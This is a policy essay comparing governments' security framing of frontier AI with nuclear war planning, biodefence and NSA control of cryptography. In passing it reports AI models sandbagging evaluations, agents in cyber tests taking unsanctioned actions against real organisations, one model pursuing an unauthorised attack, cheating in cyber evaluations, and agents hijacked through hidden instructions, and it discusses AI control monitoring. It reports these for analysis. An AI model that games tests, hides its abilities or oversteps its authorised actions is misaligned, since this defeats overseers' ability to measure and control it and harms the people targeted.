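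Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, so it did not have to decide whether Amodei was right. It resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The Pentagon's concern that a model might refuse an order therefore prevailed over Amodei's concern that it might carry one out badly. The board that reviewed Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954 had also accepted that a man could be loyal and still be a security risk.

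The effects were much milder than in 1954. Oppenheimer never regained his clearance, whereas Anthropic kept its models, its customers and its access to the White House. It signed the accord there four days after losing the appeal. In April, the NSA was using one of its models while the Pentagon was calling the company a risk, according to reporting that Mitchell cites. The ruling may matter more for other companies. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the act against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. A company that wanted to limit military use of a model would have to weigh that risk before raising the limits with its customer.

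### Technical staff in Britain

Technical staff have kept more authority in Britain. Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's vice-chair, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute moved from the technology department to the Cabinet Office, another civilian department, in July 2026, and its scientists run its tests. It cannot compel companies, but Transformer reports that it appears to have more influence across government than its American counterpart, because its findings reach regulators and it works with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre.

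In September 2025 the institute appointed as interim director a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. He came from the part of the security world that builds and studies AI, so his career does not fit a simple contest between scientists and security officials. The American vacancy owes at least as much to presidential politics as to security thinking.

British ministers may also have less reason to overrule their scientists. Most of the leading companies are American, so few British decisions can determine whether one succeeds or fails. This also limits what the scientists can do with their authority, because American companies and officials can keep a new model from them.

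### How the companies' position differs from the nuclear case

The American government controlled everything needed to build a bomb, so physicists without clearance could not work on weapons, though they could still do physics. AI companies own the models and most of the computers needed to train them, so officials have to ask them for access.

The companies also employ or trained many of the people the government needs. Burns came from Anthropic and Christiano from OpenAI. If the White House turns away candidates because it dislikes their former employers, it will have fewer people to choose from. The companies can hire those it rejects, whereas Oppenheimer's colleagues had no private hydrogen bomb project to join.

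This makes AI experts harder to silence, but it gives the authority to companies rather than to scientists themselves. An OpenAI researcher who thinks the company's next model is dangerous depends on the company for access to the evidence, much as a weapons physicist depended on the Atomic Energy Commission. Company executives also stand to profit from judging a model safe enough to release, whereas the members of Oppenheimer's committee would not have made a fortune by building the hydrogen bomb.

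The Trump administration has largely accepted the companies' role. "It is the people at the labs who have to accept responsibility," Bessent said in October, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. He also called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist, so he was willing to let them manage the danger without accepting their view of how large it was.

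The events of 2026 suggest that the government finds it easier to stop a company from supplying a model than to make it supply one on the government's terms. In June it invoked export law to get Anthropic to withdraw two models from foreign users. In the Pentagon dispute it could exclude Anthropic from defence work, but it did not get Claude without the company's conditions. The Defense Production Act might let a president try to force a company to supply a model, though the law is untested on a company that objects to how the armed forces would use its product.

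## Which risks are studied and which are left out

For most of the Cold War, American war planners calculated how much of a city a nuclear weapon would knock down but ignored how much it would burn. They knew that Hiroshima had burned, and nobody seems to have ordered them to leave fire out. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden, a historian of nuclear weapons at Stanford University, concluded that the planners counted what their organisation already knew how to measure. If she is right, a security institution can neglect a danger that its own staff know about, even if it censors no one.

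### How fire dropped out of the war plans

Burr (2004), in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, describes Eden's main example, a 300-kiloton bomb exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. The blast would crush the Pentagon and knock down nearby buildings. Heat would ignite paper, wood and furniture over a much larger area, and within tens of minutes the fires would merge into a "mass fire" covering 40 to 65 square miles. Such fires would double the damage from a modern weapon, by what Eden called a very conservative estimate. Planners who left out fire damage underestimated civilian deaths and asked for more weapons than their goals required.

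Eden explains this with the idea of an organisational frame, which determines "what counts as problems", how an organisation represents and tries to solve them, and what it requires of a solution (quoted in Hughes 2006, *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*). The US Air Force's frame came from its pre-war doctrine of precision bombing with high explosives against particular factories and bridges. The British, who bombed whole cities at night, learned to value incendiaries.

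After World War II, American survey teams went to Hiroshima and Nagasaki with instructions to measure the blast damage. Harold Brode, a physicist who spent the first decades of his career studying nuclear blast before turning to fire, writes in *Book Review on Fire* (2005) that some of the survey's authors were annoyed that fire had interfered with their measurements, although they also recorded the fire damage in detail. Civil engineers who understood how buildings respond to force then helped design the targeting method, but no comparable experts on fire took part. By the early 1950s, analysts could give each target a "vulnerability number" that predicted blast damage with considerable accuracy. For a test in Nevada in March 1953, officials made a house highly fire-resistant to see what the blast alone would do to it.

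The one large study of fire treated thousands of simultaneous fires in a city like an ordinary fire spreading from one place. It produced no method of prediction, and officials concluded from this that nobody could predict fire. By 1960 a new analyst would have found a tested method for predicting blast but none for fire, so leaving fire out looked like good scientific practice.

In late 1960 the defence secretary, the president's science adviser and the head of the Navy all complained that the first unified US war plan counted only blast damage. The planning staff answered in a study the following June that firestorms "may or may not occur". In 1983 Brode and a colleague argued that planners could predict fire damage as reliably as blast damage, and the Defense Nuclear Agency paid for work on a method. Vice-Admiral Michael Colley cancelled the research in the early 1990s. "Fire is gravy,"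 he said, meaning that it only added to the destruction and nobody needed to measure it.

### Objections to Eden's account

In *Whole World on Fire*, a hostile review, the physicist Zimmerman (2005) accused Eden of inventing a conspiracy. He saw "government at work as usual", with poorly paid people under pressure and an agency slow to change. He also pointed out that there was no reliable way to calculate mass fires until the 1980s. Eden (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, replied that she had argued against a conspiracy, and Brode, who thought he would have noticed one, agreed with her. Zimmerman's explanation is close to hers on this point.

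One letter in the documents Burr collected suggests that Eden may have been too quick to reject explanations based on the interests of the people involved. In 1957 John Morse, an aide at the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that a Pentagon study had recommended counting the "bonus" effects of nuclear weapons so that planners could use smaller ones. He said the Pentagon had "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy. Morse mentioned fallout and not fire, and a single letter cannot prove a policy, but someone apparently had a reason to avoid counting these effects.

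Hughes, a historian of technology, suggested that planners found mass fire too horrible to think about, or feared that the public would. Eden replied in *Response to My Critics* (2006) that she had looked for such feelings and found no particular sensitivity about fire. The sociologist Cunningham, in a generally admiring review titled *Whole World on Fire* (2005), thought readers might wonder whether Eden relied too much on a few central participants.

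A more serious problem is that Eden, as she admits, treated a disputed scientific question as settled. Brode and the MIT physicist Theodore Postol had convinced her that fire was predictable, and she decided to write as though the argument were over. But a 1979 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, said that researchers had studied mass fires intensely and still had no basis for estimating how likely they were. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found that models of how fires start and spread in cities were still inadequate. That report was about how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, which is harder to predict than whether a district would burn, but its finding gives the planners some support.

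Eden's argument about the neglect of fire has some support, since fire remains poorly understood 80 years after Hiroshima partly because so few people worked on it. Brode believed that the first war plans might have looked different if scientists had put as much early effort into fire as into blast. Eden concedes that she could not compare the United States with Britain or the Soviet Union, so we can't tell whether the neglect came from military planning in general or from the history of one air force.

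### What her account predicts for AI

A security institute has to find out what an enemy could do with a model, so it hires experts in hacking, chemistry and biology to build tests that a model passes or fails. Officials can then attach rules to the scores, as Trump did in June 2026 when he made a classified cyber test the trigger for reviewing a new model. If AI institutes behave like Eden's planners, they will work mostly on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which have both an adversary and a measurable threshold. They will do less on accidents, loss of control and social harms such as bias or unemployment. Because they work for the state, they will also do little on the state's own use of AI.

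Loss of control may still be studied under a security framing, because even an institute that cared only about hackers would need to know whether the models it tests were hiding what they could do. Researchers call a model's deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". A model that can recognise a cyber test and sandbag it would get a low score and escape review.

### AISI's agenda after the renaming

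The British institute, AISI, published *Our Research Agenda* on 6 May 2025, less than three months after it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. The agenda lists six kinds of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience. The first three are about people with bad intentions. "Autonomous systems" mostly means loss of control. Human influence covers manipulation by AI and emotional attachment to it, and societal resilience covers what happens when many people and businesses come to depend on AI.

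Societal resilience was a new activity for AISI in 2025. Its list of problems includes unreliable outputs that endanger health, instability in markets where many AI agents interact, and "threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market". These can all arise without hostile actors, so AISI was expanding into accidents and labour effects while ministers were describing its work as protection against hostile actors. The list omits bias and discrimination, in keeping with the government's announcement that the institute would not focus on bias.

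The agenda also describes research on solutions. One team works on safeguards against misuse, while two work on loss of control. The control team assumes that a model may have bad aims and looks for ways to stop it acting on them. The alignment team tries to build models that would not have such aims. AISI also borrows methods that nuclear and aviation engineers use to trace how accidents happen, and uses them to map the risks from autonomous systems.

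AISI's alignment work has little to do with intelligence or policing. The team wants mathematical proofs that a system will be honest if its training runs to completion. In one approach, two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, in the hope that the honest one will expose the other's mistakes. A known problem is that a dishonest system can quickly produce a flawed argument, and an honest one would take impossibly long to find the flaw. AISI's mathematicians are trying to solve this for systems that do not yet exist. Such research would have been hard to justify under a strict version of the 2025 American mandate, which refers to "demonstrable risks".

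#### The Alignment Project

AISI's grants have also moved towards loss of control. In October 2024, while it was still the Safety Institute, it invited applications for grants of up to £200,000 on systemic AI safety, meaning how society copes with AI. The following April it announced 20 awards, which should have totalled no more than £4 million. After the renaming, AISI launched the £27 million Alignment Project, its largest known grant programme, which focuses on loss of control, a danger with no human adversary. It was funding 60 projects by February 2026.

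The project describes that danger in security terms. AISI's *Our priority research areas* includes research on how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that "pose risks to our collective security", and how to design systems that would not attempt them. In 2023 the government spoke of humans losing control. Officials may find it easier to fund research that mentions security, and the wording does not seem to have narrowed what researchers may study.

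The demand for measurement could narrow alignment research. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* says the project's goal is to turn alignment's "abstract conceptual challenges into measurable tasks". Brode similarly tried to quantify fire for war planners. Measurable tasks let researchers compare methods and notice when one fails. But some alignment questions, such as what a system should do when its users disagree about what is good, may never have a convincing measure, and researchers who need results before a grant ends have a reason to avoid them.

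### A count of AISI's publications

An agenda is a statement of intent, so it helps to look at what AISI has published. AISI put 97 posts on its blog between February 2024 and 26 October 2026, of which 25 came before the renaming. The table sorts each post into one category by its title and summary. The rules are:

- **Misuse** covers weapons, crime, hacking, attacks on a model's safeguards, and defence against any of these.
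- **Loss of control** covers models that act against their operators' intentions, and ways to detect, contain or prevent this.
- **Social effects** covers effects on users, workers, voters and institutions.
- **General** covers tools, testing methods, partnerships and posts that deal with several risks at once.

| Category | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 2 (8%) | 19 (26%) |
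| Loss of control | 1 (4%) | 18 (25%) |
| Social effects | 2 (8%) | 8 (11%) |
| General | 20 (80%) | 27 (38%) |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

The prediction fails for loss of control, which received almost as many posts as misuse. This result depends partly on how we classify five posts in which a model's misconduct involved hacking or took place during a hacking test. Moving them to misuse would give misuse 24 posts and loss of control 13. The change over time is less certain, because most of the early posts were general. In May 2024, for example, AISI reported on tests of models' cyber, chemical, biological and agent abilities in a single post.

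That post also supports Peter Kyle's claim that the institute had always focused on security, though the founding paper seemed to contradict him. Societal impacts were an official priority at the time, but the summary of the tests does not mention them. No title or summary from the year before the renaming mentions bias or discrimination either. AISI had apparently done little work on bias before the government removed it from the mandate in 2025.

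AISI has continued to publish studies of AI's social effects, including how chatbots persuade people, whether they misinform voters and why they flatter users. In February 2026 it reported a pilot study, run alongside the government's new Future of Work Unit, that measured how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks. The study did not examine who might lose a job as a result, although the agenda had named labour-market changes as a risk.

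None of the 97 posts is about the government's own use of AI. This is the clearest gap in the record, and it existed both before and after AISI changed its name.

#### What the count misses

Blog posts vary too much for their number to measure effort. The announcement of 60 alignment grants and a short case study by AISI's engineers each count as one post. The count also leaves out AISI's technical papers. The microbiologists who complained in 2005 about biodefence funding had a similar problem, because they counted the names of microbes in grant summaries.

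Secrecy distorts the count more. AISI says that it "cannot publish the full scope" of its methods and objectives, and the agenda gives no details of its work on dual-use science, which includes chemical and biological dangers. After the renaming, AISI published no post specifically about biology until 26 October 2026, when two appeared. It was probably withholding its most sensitive results, so the earlier lack of posts doesn't mean that it had lost interest in biological weapons. Misuse therefore probably makes up more than 26% of its work, and loss of control a smaller share than the count suggests. Even so, 18 posts and a £27 million grant fund show that AISI has not neglected loss of control.

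### What the American centre has published

A count would be less informative for the American centre, because it has kept most of its evaluations private. The results it has released fit the prediction better than AISI's do.

In July 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it issued draft guidance on the misuse of dual-use models, so its interest in adversaries predates its change of name. Late that year, it and its British counterpart, AISI, tested a model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and both institutes published the results. Under its new name, CAISI published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. In July 2026, weeks after White House officials had told it to stop publishing, CAISI released a joint assessment with AISI of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The two institutes found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American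 models.

DualChem, the first benchmark from the centre's partnership with Scale AI, contains 600 chemistry questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules, whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop reports that Scale asked which national-security area to start with, and that the government chose chemistry. Of the roughly 30 models tested, most got about half the questions right, and the best got about two-thirds. Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. This is useful work, and it has both a potential adversary and a score, as Eden's account would lead us to expect.

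The centre has published nothing comparable on labour, discrimination or the government's own AI. Until the autumn of 2026 it had also published little or nothing comparable on loss of control. Its staff may have studied the subject, but any results were not public.

### The guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. The practices concern what the agencies call an "SI control incident". According to The Vanguard USA, this is an event in which an agent takes significant action that neither its operator nor "any adversarial source" directed, and that undermines the limits or human oversight the operator had set.

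American security agencies had therefore described a danger that, by definition, involves no adversary. A year earlier, CAISI had tested how easily an attacker could hijack DeepSeek's agents with hidden instructions. A hijacked agent would not meet the new definition, because it would be following the attacker's instructions. The prediction that security bodies will ignore risks without an adversary now looks much weaker, although the guidance contains no research findings and companies are free to ignore it.

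The practices call in general terms for companies to limit what an agent can reach, watch for unexpected behaviour, be ready to shut it down, and check that their controls work before restarting it. Companies should also ask outsiders to assess their precautions, report incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA, and share details with the public early "where appropriate". ExecutiveGov traces the practices to NIST's existing advice on computer security incidents, a recommendation in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and a workshop in May 2026. So officials had begun the work before the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, though the break-ins made it more urgent.

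The White House has also asked the president's science advisers to study the subject. The Super Intelligence Force gave them three topics for their study of AI's risks, including "model control and accountability". The phrase could cover anything from deceptive models to who pays for the damage, but its inclusion suggests that the group did not want to confine the study to foreign enemies.

### Loss of control as a security incident

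Security institutions found a way to study loss of control partly because researchers treated the model as an adversary. In AI control, researchers assume that the model may be trying to steal data or sabotage its developer's work, and they test whether monitors would catch it. Companies and intelligence agencies have long protected themselves against disloyal employees in much the same way. AISI writes in its agenda that its control team expects to learn from security methods designed for human threats.

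AISI built its cyber tests to learn what criminals could do with a model, but the tests also revealed what a model might do on its own. Between late July and late September 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It tightened the security of its tests and, in October, published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack. It also found cheating in every one of its evaluations of cyber ability. The survey teams in Hiroshima had likewise recorded fire while measuring blast, but the planners who received their reports made little use of the information.

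The incident approach has advantages. It calls for companies to preserve evidence and makes someone responsible for stopping the system. Reports of near misses can also reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt, as they have in aviation.

Treating loss of control as an incident also changes the research question. An incident has a beginning, and it breaks a rule that an operator has set. Suppose many companies tell their trading agents to sell whenever prices fall quickly, and the agents together crash a market by following those instructions. People have lost control of the result, but there is no control incident because every agent did what it was told. Gradual loss of control, in which AI systems acquire economic and political influence, also has no moment at which anyone would file a report.

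Responding to incidents also tends to favour containment over prevention. Of AISI's 18 blog posts on loss of control since the renaming, most are about measuring, catching or containing bad behaviour. Two are about why models behave badly, and only the announcement of the Alignment Project's grants is mainly about building models that would not try to misbehave. The imbalance in AISI's work is smaller than it looks from the blog, because the alignment team also publishes elsewhere. Its members wrote in May 2025 that no known technical safeguard would be reliable for systems "past AGI", meaning beyond human-level general intelligence. If they are right, better monitors will delay the problem but not solve it.

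The official definition matters more in the United States, where no public research programme like the Alignment Project accompanies the guidance. Reports of control incidents will go to CAISSI and the NSA, and neither has promised to publish them. Congress is considering a Senate bill that would make large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon report security incidents within 72 hours. The bill would not require this of companies that sell mainly to the public, even though their models could behave just as badly.

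### Where others study the excluded subjects

A gap in a security institute's work does the most harm when nobody else can fill it, but bias is among the best-studied subjects in AI. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The products made almost no mistakes with lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to about a third of darker-skinned women. The researchers did not need the companies' permission because anyone could use the products. In 2019 NIST, the American centre's parent agency, found that many face-recognition systems produced more false matches for some ethnic groups than for others. That study involved an easily measured error rate and no adversary, and it shows that a government laboratory can study this kind of harm when its mandate allows.

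Economists study AI's effects on work using surveys and payroll records, which no AI company controls, so they don't need to test unreleased models. Regulators of particular industries handle most ordinary accidents. In 2021 the American road safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, a stronger requirement than any that applies to developers of frontier models.

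These researchers may still miss problems that begin inside an AI company. If a new model discriminates, outsiders can discover it only after release. They also cannot easily study how companies use AI agents to build the next model, where many researchers expect loss of control to begin. AISI has had more effect there because it can test models and monitors that few others can access.

The state's own use of AI is harder to study. In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported that a British government system for detecting benefit fraud had singled out people unequally by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department responsible had found this in an internal assessment, which became public after a charity, the Public Law Project, requested it under freedom of information law. Britain's intelligence agencies are exempt from that law, so nobody could use it to check whether their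 systems have the same problem.

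## Other explanations, and the case of cryptography

Governments might have made many of these changes without the security frame. They may have been reacting to models that had become dangerously good at hacking. They may have dropped the word "safety" because they disliked regulation, or officials who valued safety research may have renamed it so that it could continue. The nuclear comparison predicts that a security institution first takes over a subject, the research then changes, and the change outlasts the threat that prompted it, while the other explanations predict different timing.

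### Whether the institutions followed the danger

If AI models' improved hacking ability caused the reframing, institutions should have changed soon after a measured jump in that ability, and their new work should address what the jump made possible. They should also lose interest if the danger fades, unlike Kennedy's administration, which built its missiles after the missile gap had disappeared. Nobody can check that last prediction yet, because the models are still improving.

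Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute show when models became better at hacking. In the simpler kind, a model must break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded at them 73% of the time. The institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

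The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulation that the earlier version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10. The institute also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

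The simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The results show that Mythos Preview could attack a small, poorly protected network that it had already entered, but not what it could do to a well-defended one. The doubling times are also rough, since only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Neither problem affects the timing of the jump.

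The jump came too late to explain the new names. Britain renamed its institute two months before any model had completed an expert task and fourteen months before Mythos Preview. The American taskforce with the security agencies began even earlier. Peter Kyle cited a rise in dangerous capabilities when he defended the renaming, and the rise was real, since the best models of early 2024 could barely manage beginners' tasks. But models improved throughout this period, so a minister could have given the same reason in almost any month.

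AI models' hacking ability explains the events of 2026 much better. The Decoder, summarising the *New York Times*, dates the White House's change of mind to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, and says officials were using the British testing system as a template. By early May the administration was considering reviews of new models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that many of the ideas had already appeared in the Biden order that Trump revoked. The technology is probably part of the reason two presidents with such different views of regulation arrived at similar measures.

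The danger does not explain the form the American review took. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that models might go through a process and be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The FDA is a civilian regulator that publishes its reasons for approving a drug. Four weeks later Trump gave the NSA the lead role and classified the test. The NSA's skill at hacking is a good reason to involve it, but Britain faced the same models, had similar expertise at GCHQ, and still left the testing to an institute that published its results.

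### Whether governments were avoiding regulation

A government that opposed regulation would drop the word "safety" after an election or a change in the political mood, regardless of what the models could do. It would also loosen its control over companies, whereas the nuclear comparison predicts tighter control. The American record of 2025 fits this well. Trump ended compulsory reporting on his first day in office, and the AI Safety Institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, contained neither "safety" nor "security".

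The timing of the British name change also suggests American influence. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Axios (2025) revealed the British plan later that week and linked it to Washington's turn away from safety. Kyle had just called AI a technology to "supercharge, not suppress". But when he announced the new name, three days after Vance's speech, he also announced a new team shared with the Home Office, which must have taken more than three days to arrange. Ministers had probably settled on the change before Vance spoke, though perhaps not before Trump's election.

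Some evidence points the other way. Less than a week before the American institute was renamed, the planned name was still Center for AI Safety and Leadership, so the administration had no settled objection to the word "safety". A dislike of regulation also cannot explain why Trump set up a review of frontier models in June 2026, or why his Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two of them from foreign users. That dislike does help explain why the review was so mild. According to the Brennan Center, David Sacks helped persuade Trump to postpone the order in May, and dropped his opposition once officials had shortened the review period. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that Mythos had done very little to change the administration's overall approach.

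### Whether "security" protected the safety work

Officials trying to save a safety programme would change its label when it was in danger but keep its duties. The American institute was in danger in early 2025. Fortune (2025) reported in February that its director had just left, its parent agency had no permanent head, and staff faced dismissal. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy called the institute "the only office protecting us against catastrophe". The draft announcement that Axios described kept most of the institute's duties. A statement that MacKenzie quotes credited the institute's survival to support from both parties and from industry.

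If American officials were protecting the institute's work, they protected only part of it, because the final mandate left out the tests for dangerous autonomous behaviour that Biden had told the institute to run.

Britain fits this explanation better, because its institute kept studying loss of control and created its largest grant programme for that research. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute announced a report on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee, and a partnership with Microsoft "to strengthen frontier AI safety". Its staff evidently still felt free to use the word "safety". The tactic also has precedents. Navy officials once invented a military use for oceanography that they wanted to fund, and biodefence money paid for research on dysentery.

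No official has admitted to such a motive, but admitting it would have defeated the purpose, so the lack of an admission proves little. The continuity in Britain is equally consistent with a minister who wanted a better name but no change to the research. That continuity does count against the nuclear comparison, at least for the first eighteen months or so.

Opposition to regulation therefore best explains the American changes of 2025, and the models' hacking ability best explains the government's decision to act in 2026. The security frame is the most convincing explanation for the classified threshold, the NSA's leading role and the halt to CAISI's reports. There is less to explain in Britain, where the research agenda changed little after the renaming.

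### The NSA and the cryptographers

The nuclear comparison also assumes that a security agency can keep control of a subject once it has claimed it. The NSA claimed cryptography but failed to keep control of it. At the time, the mathematician Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, expected mathematicians to be the next to lose their freedom from government controls, after physicists at Los Alamos and biologists in 1976, when rules on genetic engineering arrived.

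Until the 1970s governments did nearly all serious work on codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT soon devised a practical system based on similar ideas. The NSA worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or would notice weaknesses in the codes it was already reading. It also worried that new theory could shorten the life of its own equipment, some of which dated from soon after the Second World War.

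*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that in 1977 an engineering society received a letter warning that papers at its coming symposium might break the law on arms exports. The writer, Joseph Meyer, worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied any attempt at suppression, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, with professors presenting some of their students' papers so that their universities would defend the presenters if the government prosecuted.

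In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied to patent an encryption device that one of its professors, George Davida, had invented. Six months later Davida received a secrecy order, under which he risked two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles. The Patent Office gave no reason, end date or means of appeal. It sent a similar order to three engineers in Seattle who had invented a cheap voice scrambler. After a public outcry, the government lifted both orders within the year.

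The NSA also tried to influence grants. From 1977 the National Science Foundation sent it cryptography proposals for comment, but refused to accept objections without reasons. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Adleman and Rivest and suggested that they seek NSA funding instead. The foundation funded Adleman anyway, on condition that he wait up to 60 days for officials to review any result that might need classifying before he released it. MIT objected to the same condition for Rivest and negotiated different wording.

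The NSA then asked for a system of review. A group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, with the NSA's chief lawyer, considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because the members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 the group proposed a voluntary system, in which authors could send the NSA a paper when they sent it to a journal. Only Davida dissented, fearing that this would lead to a compulsory system.

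Accounts of how well the review worked conflict. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers reviewed by 1982, which would be a large share of a field that, by the same account, produced fewer than 100 a year. Wallerstein also reports that the NSA had concerns about two of the papers, both resolved to everyone's satisfaction. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce 1984) calls the system a failure and quotes a 1982 book saying that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Many authors probably cooperated, while others refused and published without penalty.

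### Why open research grew

Cryptographers held the first of their large annual conferences at Santa Barbara in 1981, the year the review began. A single online archive now receives more than 2,000 cryptography papers a year. The NSA had asked for legislation to restrict publication, according to The Encryption Compendium, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration would support it. Without a law like the Atomic Energy Act, the agency had to rely on arms-export rules. In 1978 the Justice Department advised that using those rules to stop private scientists from publishing their ideas was unconstitutional.

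Businesses wanted the research. Pierce reports that American banks were moving about $400 billion a day by computer, and that many large companies already used scramblers or encryption. This demand gave cryptographers allies inside the government. In December 1979, a National Security Council subcommittee asked the commerce secretary as well as the defence secretary for a national policy (NTIA). Wallerstein himself noted that too much secrecy could damage national security, because foreign agents might manipulate unprotected financial data.

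Universities resisted wider controls too. In August 1982 officials used the threat of export law to remove more than a hundred unclassified papers from an optics symposium in San Diego. Three years later President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, which said that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If the government wanted to keep federally funded basic research secret, it had to classify it. The directive made an exception for existing statutes, so export law still applied to unclassified findings. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes continuing conflict over NSA reviews of material for open meetings.

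The disputes of the 1990s were mostly about software. In April 1993 the White House proposed that telephones use Clipper, a government encryption chip whose keys officials would hold. It called the scheme "a voluntary program" (ACM 1994), but few companies or customers wanted it. In 1994 the State Department let anyone export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* but required a licence to export a disk containing the same code.

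Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government in 1995. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the export rules were an unconstitutional restraint on his speech, then withdrew the ruling so that more judges could hear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before that hearing took place. In April 2000 another appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code as speech.

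The lawsuits put pressure on the government, but open research had already been growing for nearly twenty years, so they cannot have started that growth. Commercial loss was probably the stronger reason for relaxing the rules. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States that foreign customers could buy instead of restricted American ones.

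### The reviews of 1981 and 2026

Trump's Executive Order 14409 also created a voluntary review centred on the NSA, and the government can again use export law to press for cooperation. According to Pierce, the NSA threatened to enforce restrictive laws when cryptography authors did not cooperate. In 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic before the new review had begun. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that the voluntary arrangements "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". Davida feared the same in 1981.

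But the NSA promised to explain to the cryptographers, as far as it could, any change it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a second opinion from five people, and the president's science adviser appointed three of them. AI developers may not know in advance where the classified threshold lies, and the order describes no appeal.

Wallerstein thought the older review was workable because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, the NSA understood the work, and few papers caused problems. Frontier AI also has few developers, and the NSA understands hacking. But problems will be much more common if each generation of models is better at hacking than the last, because nearly every leading model could then cross a fixed threshold.

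The reviews also cover different things. In 1981 the NSA advised researchers on whether to publish their findings, and they normally did publish. In 2026 the government reviews a product that the developer will usually sell, and it keeps its own findings secret. Cryptographers could also check a colleague's proof without permission, whereas scientists who want to study an unreleased model need access from the company. Reagan's directive offers little help, since its definition of fundamental research excludes companies' proprietary work.

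### Which precedent fits AI

Five features help determine whether a government can control a technology. The table scores how closely frontier AI resembles each precedent, where 0 means hardly at all, 1 partly and 2 closely.

| Feature of frontier AI | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scarce material:** training needs thousands of advanced chips, but running a finished model needs far fewer | 1: every bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium | 1: some samples are hard to get, but many agents occur in nature | 0: an ordinary computer is enough |
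| **Private ownership:** companies own the leading models | 0: the American government owned the weapons and their fuel | 1: companies and universities hold samples, often under government rules | 2: companies and individuals own their programs |
| **Commercial use:** millions of customers pay for AI | 0: the weapons have none, and reactors are a separate product | 1: mainly vaccines, drugs and tests | 2: banks, and later most online businesses, depend on it |
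| **Ease of copying:** anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them exactly | 0: a thief with a design must still build the bomb | 1: a sample multiplies, but only in skilled hands | 2: software copies just as easily |
| **Capable states:** the United States and China lead | 2: only two states had the bomb from 1949 to 1952 | 0: dozens of countries have capable laboratories | 0: many countries had skilled cryptographers by the 1990s |
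| **Total out of 10** | **3** | **4** | **6** |

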